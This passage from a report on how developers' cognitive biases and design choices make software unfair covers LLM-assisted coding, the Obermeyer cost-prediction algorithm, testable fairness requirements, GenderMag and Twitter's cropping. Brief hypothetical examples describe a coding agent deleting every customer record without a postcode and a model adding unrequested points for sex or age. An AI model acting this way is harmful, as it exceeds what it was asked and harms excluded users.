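| Comparison | Rates an option differently beside another | Under 10 | – |
| Resort to default | Accepts the default option | None | – |
| Conspiracy | Sees meaning where there is none | None | – |

Zhou and colleagues judged 983 of the 2,013 actions (48.8%) to be biased. According to the paper's results section, 456 of the 808 interactions with a model (56.4%) involved a bias. That leaves 527 biased actions among the 1,205 that did not involve a model, or 43.7%. The introduction also gives 56.4% as the share of interactions with a model that were biased, but the abstract gives it as the share of biased actions that were interactions with a model. The counts in the results section put that share at 46.4%.

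Developers were therefore more likely to show a bias when they interacted with a model. They also reversed more of these interactions (29.5%) than of their other actions (22.2%). But the biases don't seem to explain the difference, because developers reversed 29.8% of the biased interactions and about 29% of the rest. Fixation was the clearest exception. One participant ran into an error with code she had copied from ChatGPT and kept duplicating the same block, blaming the software environment, until she noticed that the file path was wrong.

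In the ten older categories, developers reversed 27% of their biased actions, compared with almost 80% in the earlier study. This could mean that mistakes have smaller consequences when developers use a language model, or that people are slower to notice faults in code they did not write. It is unclear which explanation is right, because the studies involved different people doing different work.

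In this study, "generalization" includes stereotyping, so its use of "cognitive bias" is closer to the fairness-debt meaning than the mapping study's is. But the examples are about developers' views of their tools. One participant stopped using a model for any debugging after it failed to fix one bug.

### When people mainly review code

Zhou and colleagues argue that language models change programming from producing solutions to evaluating them. Coding agents, which can edit files and run commands themselves, take this further. A developer may approve an agent's solution without having thought of another, and so anchor on the agent's first answer instead of their own first idea. The developer may also accept the answer because a machine produced it, which psychologists call automation bias.

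*How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a study plan with no reported results yet, gives a reason to expect over-reliance on AI-generated code. Reading code takes time and effort, and developers tend to avoid it when their priority is finishing the task. Reading every generated line closely also loses some of the speed that made the tool attractive.

An automated review can also narrow what people look at. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs, sometimes starting from a review written by a language model. Developers who had the model's review tended to look at the places it flagged instead of searching elsewhere. They found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. For example, if a model's review covers variable names but omits a rule that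 rejects applicants without a fixed address, a person who starts from that review may well spend their time on the variable names.

Carefully reading the code isn't enough when an agent can also act. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who used coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent might ask permission to "clean" a customer database and then delete every record with no postcode, which would remove homeless customers from the data even if the code were correct.

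Developers' over-reliance on AI has limits. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that developers ultimately keep only 52% of the suggestions they get from AI, and treats this as a sign that they accept too much at first. It also suggests that many do check the code eventually. But they are more likely to discard code that fails than code that works badly for other people.

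Developers can also pass their own biases to the model. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* reports real prompts in which the developer said a piece of code was unnecessary and then asked "Am I right?" Such cues were rare. The most common kind, confirmation bias, appeared in 0.57% of coding prompts, which the researchers consider a minimum. A reviewer with access to the prompts can look for leading questions about features that some users depend on.

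The project's logs are another source of evidence. If a developer approved a 2,000-line change a minute after the agent proposed it, they can't have read all of it first.

### Whether these errors make software unfair

The two observational studies measured reversed work, not discrimination against users. Developers reverse an action when they notice a problem, and the compulsory surname field causes no problem for a developer who has a surname. The code runs and the tests pass, so the action is counted as a success. Conversely, the developer who spent 18 minutes collecting data by hand wasted his own time but harmed no group of users. The 48.8% figure is therefore not the share of development work that leads to unfairness.

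*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested the link to unfairness more directly. The researchers asked roughly 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them on a university training course, to each write a program that predicts people's mathematical ability from the biographical details on a job application. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers knew. The researchers also tested the programs on pairs of applicants identical except for gender.

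The engineers were randomly assigned to four groups. One received data with a realistic flaw in how people had been selected for it, and another received data without the flaw. The other two received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also received a plain-language guide to correcting the flaw.

The flawed data caused most of the bias in the predictions. The engineers also took a test of implicit bias about gender and careers, which is meant to detect attitudes that people don't report. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on this test. But engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, so averaging across genders improved the predictions.

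This experiment is the best evidence here on the fairness-debt meaning of cognitive bias, and it suggests that replacing prejudiced programmers would achieve less than replacing bad data. But the researchers had already chosen what to predict and which data to supply, and in a real project developers' attitudes might matter most in those choices. The experiment also covered only one task, and a test of implicit bias may poorly predict how someone will act at work.

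Better data also led the engineers who received it to spend more hours on their programs, and about a third of its benefit came from this extra effort. Judgement and data are therefore not entirely separate causes, and a reviewer who finds careless work should check whether the team's data was good enough to justify more care.

### Debiasing people and tasks

Debiasing means preventing cognitive biases or reducing their effects. Mohanani and colleagues describe four increasingly intensive measures proposed by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff: a general warning, an explanation of which way people usually err, personal feedback, and extended training. They report that the first three rarely work and that the last can be very expensive. The alternative is to change the task so that the bias is less likely to arise.

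In planning poker, each team member privately estimates how long a job will take, and they all reveal their estimates at once so that nobody can anchor on the first one spoken. Other proposals for reducing bias include asking testers to look for evidence that a program fails and asking designers to produce several solutions before comparing them. Mohanani and colleagues found no strong evidence for any of the techniques in the articles they reviewed, and called them "untested suggestions".

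Two later experiments had more encouraging results. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, studied 410 developers in seven countries. They asked some whether they had written more than one line of code per hour on their last project, and others whether they had written fewer than 200. Everyone then estimated their actual rate. Without training, the median estimates were 10 lines per hour for the low anchor and 100 for the high one. Among developers who had just attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on cognitive bias, the medians were 10 and 30.

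The workshop seems to have removed much, but not all, of the effect. However, the untrained developers came mostly from earlier sessions, so the researchers had not assigned people to the workshop at random. They excluded three countries from this comparison to make the groups more alike. They also didn't know anyone's true rate or how long the benefit would last.

*Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese, 2025) used a better comparison. Its main experiment had 16 pairs of people, and the two people in each pair were familiar with the same software system. One person in each pair, chosen at random, attended a workshop of about an hour. Both then worked separately, thinking aloud as they suggested improvements to the system. A researcher who didn't know which of them had attended the workshop marked the biased statements.

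The workshop taught people to list several solutions, name at least one drawback of each, and name at least one risk. On average, 49.9% of the untrained participants' arguments were biased, compared with 23.1% for those who attended. Anchoring and optimism fell significantly. Confirmation bias also fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that people can learn to argue better, but it doesn't establish that they made better decisions. The researchers counted a statement as anchored if, for example, someone recommended a product without giving a reason or mentioning an alternative. Trained participants may simply have learned to say their reasons aloud. They also did the exercise on the same day as the workshop.

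The marking scheme can still help a reviewer, because it describes signs that appear in design documents and meeting notes. These include a decision with no recorded alternative, a known problem that the team declines to discuss because it has "already decided", and a confident prediction that nobody has checked. Practitioners made more biased statements than students in this experiment despite their experience, possibly because they were attached to systems they had spent years on. Borowa and colleagues advise training senior staff along with everyone else, because in a pilot session a participant kept quiet while a superior dominated the discussion.

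The 22 developers surveyed by Zhou and colleagues recommended writing tests before asking a language model for code, having the model explain its suggestions, and comparing several answers. The researchers also suggest that toolmakers add friction, such as a delay before a developer can accept code. These ideas are sensible, but the study didn't test them.

None of these techniques is specific to fairness, and the results for reminders about fairness are mixed. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, the reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing random variation rather than bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it and wrote worse programs than those who got only the reminder.

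A team could adapt the drawback exercise by asking, for each option, which users it would serve worst. For the 20-second login, someone would have to write down "people who type slowly", and the team could then allow more time or offer another way to log in. No study in this report has tested this version, but it takes a few minutes and leaves a record that a reviewer can check.

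## Requirements bias in deciding whose needs count

Before anyone writes code, a team has to decide what the system must do and for whom. Requirements bias arises if the team consults too narrow a range of people, ranks some people's needs too low, sets the system to optimise the wrong quantity, or never writes a fairness requirement.

### Who is consulted and whose needs come first

Teams often gather requirements by interviewing customers and users, but the customer who pays for a system may not be the person it affects. A council that orders software for allocating social housing will probably send its housing managers to the interviews. The managers may not know that some applicants share a phone with relatives. If the system offers a flat by text message and withdraws the offer after 24 hours, some of those applicants will miss it.

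Inviting more people may not be enough. Magazinius (2012), in *Requirements Engineering, Human Factors*, lists cognitive biases that could distort such interviews. For example, people may be too embarrassed to admit that they can't use part of a system. The listed biases are hypotheses without supporting data, but interviewers can easily follow one of the paper's suggestions and ask people to recall actual events instead of describing how a system usually behaves. An applicant who calls the old form "fine" may then mention that her daughter filled it in.

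A need can also appear in the requirements and still never reach the product, because the team keeps putting other work first. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) studied how 27 pairs of software engineering students prioritised requirements. Each pair received 24 user stories (short descriptions of something a user wants) for a system that would assess loan applications. The researchers had labelled each story fair, unfair or neutral, but the students didn't see the labels. The students gave each story a priority from one to four and were told to lower or remove the priority of any that seemed discriminatory.

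Both groups of pairs generally favoured the fair stories, but the 13 pairs with at least one LGBTQIA+ member rejected the unfair ones more consistently than the 14 pairs in which both students were heterosexual. This is weak evidence that diverse teams set fairer priorities. The researchers decided to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after the task, because that split gave them two groups of similar size, and the pairs may have differed in other ways. The researchers also told everyone to watch for unfairness, a reminder that a real list of user stories doesn't include. A team could easily copy that instruction, but the experiment didn't test its effect, because every pair received it.

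### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

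The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need, automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport to a clinic or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also mention discrimination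 and mistrust of the health system as possible causes.

The unequal access to care is social bias, while the decision to use cost as a measure of need was requirements bias. The decision was understandable, because insurers record costs carefully and the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

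### Why tests against the stated target missed the fault

Let R be a patient's risk score, C the patient's costs in the following year and H the number of active chronic conditions. If a score predicts costs equally well for both groups, then patients with the same score should go on to cost the same on average:

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White]

This was roughly true. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But to direct care to the sickest patients, the hospital needed a different condition to hold:

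E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

A team that tested only the first condition would have found almost nothing wrong. More claims data would not have fixed the problem, because it would have made the cost predictions more precise, including the lower ones for Black patients. Removing race from the inputs would not have helped either, since the algorithm already excluded it.

Comparing costs with illness separately for each race reveals the model's fault, and Obermeyer and colleagues found it that way. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, because cost is reliable and well measured. Their finding shows that this is too pessimistic about validity checks in general. Obermeyer and colleagues could make the comparison because they had diagnoses and laboratory results from the patients' medical records.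 A reviewer likewise needs a second measure of what the system is for, preferably from a different source than the target.

Human oversight didn't correct the fault either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

### What changed with a different target

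Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated a programme with no health gap at the threshold. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

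| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected group accounted for less of the total cost. If a hospital's only aim were to find expensive patients, the first model would be the best of the three. The hospital therefore has to decide what the programme is for before anyone can say which model is most accurate.

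The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Even a count of chronic conditions is an imperfect target, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

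A team may be able to compare targets before it builds the full system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the same three targets. With data on only 1,024 patients, the method could identify which target led to the least bias, though someone still has to think of the targets to compare.

### How practitioners handle fairness requirements

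In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who work on AI systems, with projects in 23 countries. Twelve defined fairness mainly in terms of data quality, ten in terms of how the model behaves and four as an ethical responsibility. Some confused it with accuracy. One said a model is fair if its accuracy exceeds 80%, but a model can be 85% accurate and still be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 15% of its users.

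Ten participants derived their fairness requirements from problems they noticed in the data. Only three described turning concerns into measurable, documented goals, and two relied on experts or other stakeholders. One participant gave the example "the model shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types", which is about roads rather than people. This could matter for fairness if poor districts had more unpaved roads, but then the requirement should mention those districts. Eleven participants recorded fairness requirements on shared platforms such as Jira, and ten had no official documentation.

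Few teams checked fairness directly. According to the paper's results section, three participants used explicit fairness metrics, twelve did little or no evaluation, and eleven relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. A table in the same paper gives these counts as two, eight and sixteen.

When Boufaied and colleagues asked what made fairness difficult, twelve participants mentioned data problems, such as too few examples of some groups or restricted access. Four mentioned unclear definitions or metrics, and only one mentioned lack of time. Their answers about trade-offs suggest competing priorities matter much more than these counts imply. Sixteen left fairness out of the decision when it competed with performance, usability or deadlines, and sixteen put new features ahead of it. One participant explained, "we didn't have a requirement for fairness, so there wasn't a trade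 off". A manager said a team would put fairness aside unless it was an explicit product requirement.

These numbers don't represent the whole industry. The participants were volunteers, mostly from teams of four to twelve people, and large companies with dedicated fairness staff may work differently. The interviewers explained fairness to participants who didn't know the term, and people tend to overstate their good practices, so the study probably makes ordinary practice look better than it is.

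### How the word "requirement" affects designers

Calling something a requirement gives it authority. This helps when the requirement concerns fairness, but it can also discourage people from questioning a badly chosen target. *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph, 2019) reports two experiments in which postgraduate students had an hour to design a health and fitness app on paper. They all received the same 25 wishes for the app, but some saw them worded as ideas ("The system might measure calorie intake") and others as requirements ("The system shall measure calorie intake"). Judges then scored the designs from 1 to 5 without knowing who had made them.

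In the first experiment, with 42 students, designs based on requirements averaged 2.67 for originality, compared with 3.43 for designs based on ideas, but they scored higher for practicality (3.48 compared with 2.52). The second experiment, with 34 students, used requirements sorted by priority. Designs based on requirements again scored lower for originality (2.06 compared with 3.06) and higher for practicality (3.12 compared with 1.94).

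The researchers suggest that people fixate on whatever a document labels a requirement, and so may fail to question doubtful items or consider needs that nobody wrote down. The experiments only partly supported this explanation, and they weren't about fairness. Still, a developer who reads "the system shall predict next year's costs" has little reason to ask whether cost is the right thing to predict.

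Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph propose reserving the word "requirement" for needs that are important and have ample evidence behind them. A team could also write the purpose next to the target, as in "find the patients who most need care, for now by predicting their costs". Anyone who later doubts the target can then check it against the purpose.

### Writing a requirement that a team can test

Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, call for fairness requirements that are precise enough to verify. Boufaied and colleagues take an example of a vague one from their work, which can be shortened to:

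> Before: The loan system must treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background.

Nobody could say what result would break this rule. Taken literally, it might even stop the bank from considering an applicant's debts. A testable version needs to specify the groups, the outcome, the measure, the tolerance and the person responsible. If the team's concern turned out to be sex discrimination, it might write:

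> After: Among applicants who meet the bank's written affordability criteria, approval rates for women and men must not differ by more than three percentage points. Before each release, the head of credit risk checks this on at least 2,000 such applicants of each sex and stops the release if the gap is larger.

The three-point tolerance is only an illustration, and a real team should record why it chose its figure. The minimum sample matters because small samples can produce gaps by chance. If the bank approves 90% of both groups, the approval rates in samples of 100 women and 100 men could still differ by eight points. With 2,000 of each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than two points.

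A requirement can have all five parts and still specify the wrong outcome. Suppose the hospital had required that, at equal scores, average costs for Black and White patients differ by no more than 5%. The algorithm would have passed, because the gap was 3% at the median score and about 4% in the top 5% of scores. It would have failed if the same limit had applied to the number of chronic conditions, where the gap was 26.3% at the 97th percentile. The bank should also check whether its affordability criteria put one sex at a disadvantage, because the requirement does not test the criteria themselves.

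### Tools for drafting requirements

Ramadan and colleagues plan a system in which people write fairness requirements from structured templates. The system would convert the requirements into rules, generate tests and run them whenever developers change the code. The proposal has no results yet. The system could stop a team from forgetting a requirement, but it would enforce badly chosen requirements as reliably as good ones.

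ReFair, which Carmine Ferrara and colleagues presented in 2024, is used at an earlier step and recommends which protected attributes a team should consider for its kind of application. It might well have suggested race for the health-care algorithm, but a team that then compared only costs by race would have missed the problem.

A team can also use a language model to draft requirements. The draft may include groups that the team forgot, but the model has no information about whom this bank has turned away unless someone provides it. The team can test the model by giving it the description of a finished project whose omissions the team has since discovered, and checking whether the draft includes what was missed.

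### Signs of requirements bias

A reviewer can find most of the signs in documents that the project already has.

| Where to look | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| List of people consulted | Only managers or paying customers | Talk to people who will be subject to the system's decisions |
| Priorities for each release | The team keeps postponing the same group's needs | Ask who decided this and what those users do in the meantime |
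| Choice of target | The only reason given is that the data were available | Compare the target with a second measure of need or merit, for each group |
| Fairness requirements | None, or only words such as "fair" and "all users" | Ask what result would count as a failure, and who would act on it |

### When the team doesn't know who will be affected

A team can often foresee some of the affected groups before anyone has used the system. By 2019, for example, researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Some groups may be harder to name in advance, since many practitioners in the interviews worked out their fairness requirements only after looking at data. But looking at data won't reveal the needs of people who are missing from it.

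A reasonable compromise is to start with the groups the law protects and those that people in the field already worry about, then set a date for revising the list. The bank might begin with sex and age, and add recent immigrants if they complain that the system ignores their credit history abroad. It shouldn't treat every gap it finds as proof of unfairness. If it compares 20 groups using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect about one false alarm even if the system treats everyone equally. It can recheck a suspicious gap on new applicants.

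Sometimes a team knows that a group matters but can't tell who belongs to it. A bank, for example, has no good reason to ask applicants about their sexual orientation, so it can't compare approval rates by orientation. It can still require its software to let two people of the same sex apply for a joint loan, and a tester can check this in a few minutes with made-up applicants.

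## Design bias in structure and interface

Design bias enters when preconceptions or technical preferences shape the architecture or interface. It can make a product work badly for some users even when the team wrote down the right requirements. De Souza Santos and colleagues give the examples of messages that cater to certain groups, values that don't accommodate the variety of users, and features that put some groups first.

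Design bias was the cause they coded most often, but its definition is one of the loosest. Almost every decision in a project reflects some technical preference, and the definition gives no way to tell which preferences cause harm. This breadth may have contributed to the high count.

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more specific classification, which Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) summarise in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*. "Technical bias" can come from the limits of a tool or from forcing something continuous into fixed categories. For example, a form that offers only "employed" and "unemployed" has no good answer for someone who gets a few shifts a month. "Emergent bias" appears once a system is in use, often because the real users differ from the ones the designers assumed. A form designed for trained clerks may work well for them but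 poorly for members of the public filling it in at home.

### Choices that shut people out

Many of these choices are small and visible on the screen. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Choice | Example | Who has trouble | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | The list for marital status omits civil partnerships | Civil partners | Add the option, or drop the question if nothing depends on it |
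| Name format | The field accepts only the letters A to Z | People called Zoë or O'Brien | Accept any characters |
| Address format | Every previous address needs a postcode | People from Hong Kong, which has none | Make the postcode optional |
| Default | The office replies by email unless the applicant changes a setting | People who rarely go online | Ask, with no option preselected |
| Error message | "Invalid input", with no field named | People unsure of themselves with computers | Name the field and show a valid entry |
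| Feature for one group | Help is available only by phone | Deaf applicants | Add a text chat |

Choices in the architecture are harder to see and reverse than choices in the interface. Suppose a housing system uses each applicant's phone number to identify their record. Relatives who share a phone can't both apply, and rewording the screen won't help them. The team would have to give every record a new identifier and change every program that looks people up by phone number.

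A threshold can also work better for some groups than for others. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) lists biased threshold-setting among the faults that human judgement can introduce. For example, a system might compare the name on a form with the name on a bank account and allow one letter to differ. It would accept "Catherine" for "Katherine" but reject "Mohammed" for "Muhammad", because those spellings differ by two letters.

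The team also has to decide what happens after a mismatch. If the system rejects the application automatically, the applicant may never learn why. Having staff check it is better, but if the check takes ten days, people whose names have several common spellings will wait longer for their money. A reviewer should therefore compare both waiting times and final decisions between groups.

### How a GenderMag inspection works

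GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier, is the best-documented method for finding this kind of fault in an interface. A team works through a task one step at a time and asks how a fictional user, or persona, would handle each step. The personas differ in five traits, called facets, that affect how people solve problems with software.

| Facet | Abi | Tim |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Uses technology to get a task done | Also enjoys technology for its own sake |
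| Confidence with computers | Lower than their peers'; tends to blame themselves for problems | Higher than their peers'; tends to blame the technology |
| Attitude to risk | Avoids risk | Tolerates risk |
| Information processing | Reads everything relevant before acting | Follows the first promising option and backtracks if necessary |
| Learning style | Prefers a step-by-step process | Learns by trying things out, sometimes to excess |

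Abi's traits are more common among women and Tim's among men. A third persona, Pat, has a mix of both. According to *Engineering Gender-Inclusivity into Software* (2019), developers who don't use the method tend to design for people like Tim and overlook people like Abi.

This could easily turn into stereotyping, since many men work like Abi. *Finding Gender-Inclusiveness Software Issues with GenderMag* (Burnett, Peters and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version of the method that included two personas with identical traits, Patricia and Patrick, to show that the traits matter and not the person's gender. Teams can also choose the persona's gender themselves.

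A session goes as follows:

1. Choose a task that a real user would want to complete, and list the subgoals and actions it involves.
2. Choose Abi or Tim. Adapt the persona's age, job and background to the product's users, but leave the five facets alone.
3. Have one person operate the software, one take notes and one keep the session moving while the others evaluate.
4. For each subgoal, ask whether the persona would have formed it as a step towards the overall goal.
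5. For each action, ask whether the persona would take it. Then ask whether, having taken it, the persona would know that it was right and that they were making progress.
6. Answer yes, no or maybe each time, and record the reason and any facets involved.
7. Repeat the task with the other persona, and choose fixes that work for both.

If the answer is "no" or "maybe" because of one of the facets, the team has found an "inclusivity bug", a problem that disproportionately affects people with that trait. *How to Debug Inclusivity Bugs?* (Guizani, Fallatah and colleagues, 2022) adds a question about what on the screen helped or confused the persona, so the team can trace the problem to a particular label, link or page layout. After an open-source project revised its pages this way, newcomers in a laboratory test ran into 90% fewer inclusivity bugs.

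### The walkthrough on one screen

Suppose a council has an online form for hardship grants. One screen has compulsory boxes for "gross annual income" and "employer", and a Continue button. The team writes the persona Abi as a 34-year-old cleaner with two part-time jobs, both paid weekly.

| Question | Answer | Reason | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Abi have formed the subgoal of giving her yearly income? | Maybe | She wants full information before acting, and the screen doesn't explain "gross" or mention child benefit | Explain what to include, and accept weekly amounts |
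| Will Abi fill in "employer" and press Continue? | Maybe | She has two employers and one box. She avoids risk, so she may stop for fear that leaving one out counts as fraud | Let applicants add employers, and tell them they can correct answers later |
| If she types "£12,500" and presses Continue, will she know she did the right thing? | No | The form accepts only digits and replies "Invalid entry". She may blame herself and give up | Accept the pound sign and comma |

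Tim would probably skip any guidance at the top of the screen and press Continue to see what comes next. If going back clears the page, he loses his answers. A short hint beside each box, with a link to a longer explanation, and a Back button that keeps what they typed would suit both personas.

The single employer box would also cause trouble for a confident, risk-tolerant applicant with two jobs. The team noticed the problem only because they had given Abi two jobs, so the persona's circumstances deserve as much thought as the facets. GenderMag's facets don't cover disability, race or poverty either.

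Researchers have built related methods for some other differences, including age and socioeconomic status. The socioeconomic version has a persona called Dav, who has less reliable access to technology. Under its guidelines, designers should allow for interrupted sessions and avoid blaming users for technical errors. If Dav fills in the grant form on a borrowed phone, the form should let him stop and return later without leaving his bank details on the phone.

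### Results in working software

In the first field study of GenderMag, Burnett and colleagues observed four teams at three US organisations evaluating their own products. The teams found problems in 55 of the 99 subgoals and actions they examined, and tied 25 of these to a GenderMag facet. These were problems the teams expected users to have, and the study didn't check their predictions against users' behaviour.

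*GenderMag Improves Discoverability in the Field, Especially for Women* (Murphy-Hill, Elizondo and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test at Google, on a feature that lets someone reviewing a colleague's code propose a change to it directly. To find the feature, reviewers had to open a separate page and click a small pencil icon. Two GenderMag sessions, lasting about 3.5 hours in total, produced 30 findings, 22 of them related to a facet. The team fixed ten. It put a labelled button in both views of the code, changed "Save" to "Save suggestion", and made the help page easier to find.

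The researchers then compared 21,109 people who started with the old version and 31,646 who started with the new one. They measured how many comments each person wrote before first using the feature, controlling for job role and seniority. With the old version, women were 18% less likely than men to discover the feature at any given point. With the new version, the gap disappeared, and both women and men were about 2.4 times as likely to discover the feature as men using the old version.

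These results come from everyday use, and the creators of GenderMag had little involvement in the study. But the two versions were in use at different times, and Google didn't assign people to them at random. GitHub, a popular site for sharing code, had introduced a similar feature in 2018, so later recruits may have known to look for one. This could explain part of the overall rise, but it's less clear why it would close the gap between women and men. It's also unclear whether GenderMag was necessary, because an ordinary usability review might have found the hidden button too.

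### Extensions for AI products and automated inspection

*"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025) describes work with three teams whose products showed AI output to users, or soon would. The teams found 83 inclusivity bugs in how their products presented that output, and fixed 47 of them. The most common kind was output that a user persona would struggle to interpret, which accounted for 27 of the bugs.

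In five sessions with the original method, nobody considered that Abi, the persona, might not believe the AI. The researchers therefore had teams ask, before each action, what Abi would do if she believed the output and what she would do if she doubted it. One of the two teams that tried this explained that in its product "the assumption is that you believe me," and found that a doubtful user had nothing to do next.

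The fork would be useful if the grant form displayed an automatic estimate, such as "You are unlikely to qualify". An applicant who thinks the estimate is wrong needs a way to continue or to ask a person to check it. The evidence for this extension is still limited because it comes from two sessions, and all three teams used only Abi.

One of the three products, which explained how an AI played a board game, also went through a laboratory test with 69 people. Those who used the revised version understood the AI's reasoning significantly better, and the gap between genders narrowed. They weren't significantly better at predicting the AI's next move.

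Running these sessions takes staff time, so Afroz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built a tool, described in *Apply-&lt;x&gt;Mag*, that uses a language model to inspect screenshots. They tested it on seven products, using GenderMag and the socioeconomic method. People who worked on the products agreed with 97 of its 101 reports, but it missed 18 problems that human evaluators had found.

The paper reports that the tool's recall, or the share of known problems it found, was 82% to 89%. This somewhat overstates its performance, because human evaluators noticed 32 of the 97 confirmed problems it found only after seeing its reports. The tool found 65 (78%) of the 83 problems that people found without its help. People missed 32 of the 115 confirmed problems, so a team should use both the tool and human evaluators if it can.

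The tool checks one screen at a time and can miss problems that depend on a sequence. On one course website, a link labelled "Start here" led to a page with nothing about the first week, which human evaluators saw as a problem for Abi. The tool also flagged some assignment descriptions as too long, but the instructor had tried shorter ones and found that students had far more trouble with them.

### Twitter's image cropping

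People who inspect a feature for bias sometimes conclude that it shouldn't exist. Twitter used to crop photos automatically to fit its previews. A model estimated how likely people were to look at each part of a photo, and a program positioned the crop around the single highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users complained that the crops favoured light-skinned people over dark-skinned people when both were in the photo.

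In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) tested this with photos of celebrities, grouped as Black women, Black men, White women and White men. For each pair of groups, they placed one random photo from each group side by side and recorded which photo contained the highest-scoring point, repeating this 10,000 times. If the system favored neither group, each group's photo would contain that point about half the time.

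The system favoured women over men and, less strongly, White people over Black people. The largest gap was between White women and Black men. The system chose the White woman 63.5% of the time, a ratio of 0.57 between the two groups' rates, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Users had also complained that the system cropped to women's bodies, but in samples of 100 photos of each sex, no more than three crops per sample missed the head. Most of those crops focused on things like the number on a sports shirt.

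The cause of the racial gap was less clear. When the researchers scored each photo separately and compared the highest scores, the preference for White men over Black men reversed. Many of the photos had dark backgrounds, so lighter skin may have stood out more when two photos were joined. Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative and say it would not excuse the result.

Part of the fault lay in the rule that turned scores into a crop. If one person's face scores 0.51 for interest and another's scores 0.49, the two are almost tied, but the program will choose the first person every time. Everyone who posts the photo gets the same crop, so this small difference can hide the second person across the whole site.

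Twitter could have retrained the model until it favoured each group half the time. This would have satisfied demographic parity, the fairness measure used in the study, but the program would still have cut people out of photos without the consent of the person who posted them. Yee and colleagues recommended replacing this kind of cropping with a design that gives users more control, and Twitter chose to do this instead of retraining the model.

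### When to remove a feature

Removing a feature is a good remedy when users can easily do the job themselves and lose little without it. Automatic cropping met both conditions. It also had no correct answer for a model to learn, because when two people don't fit in the frame, only the person posting the photo knows which of them matters more.

Removing the health-care algorithm that predicted costs would not have solved the problem, because the hospital would still have had to choose patients somehow.

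Removing a feature can also harm a group that depends on it. Automatic captions may contain more errors for some accents, but switching them off would leave deaf viewers without captions. Before removing a feature, a team should find out who uses it and what they would do without it. Making the feature optional may be enough.

If nobody uses the answer to "marital status" on a form, deleting the question solves the problem of a missing option. A question about sex is useful even if it looks unnecessary, because the team needs the answers to compare approval rates for women and men. The team could ask that question separately, make it voluntary and keep the answers from whoever decides the application.

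### Design choices in code from language models

A developer who asks a language model for code leaves many design choices to the model. For example, the model might write a function for checking whether a name is valid that accepts only unaccented letters. If the developer asks for a function that ranks grant applicants by need, and lists age and sex among the available data, the model might give extra points to women or to people under 30 without being asked.

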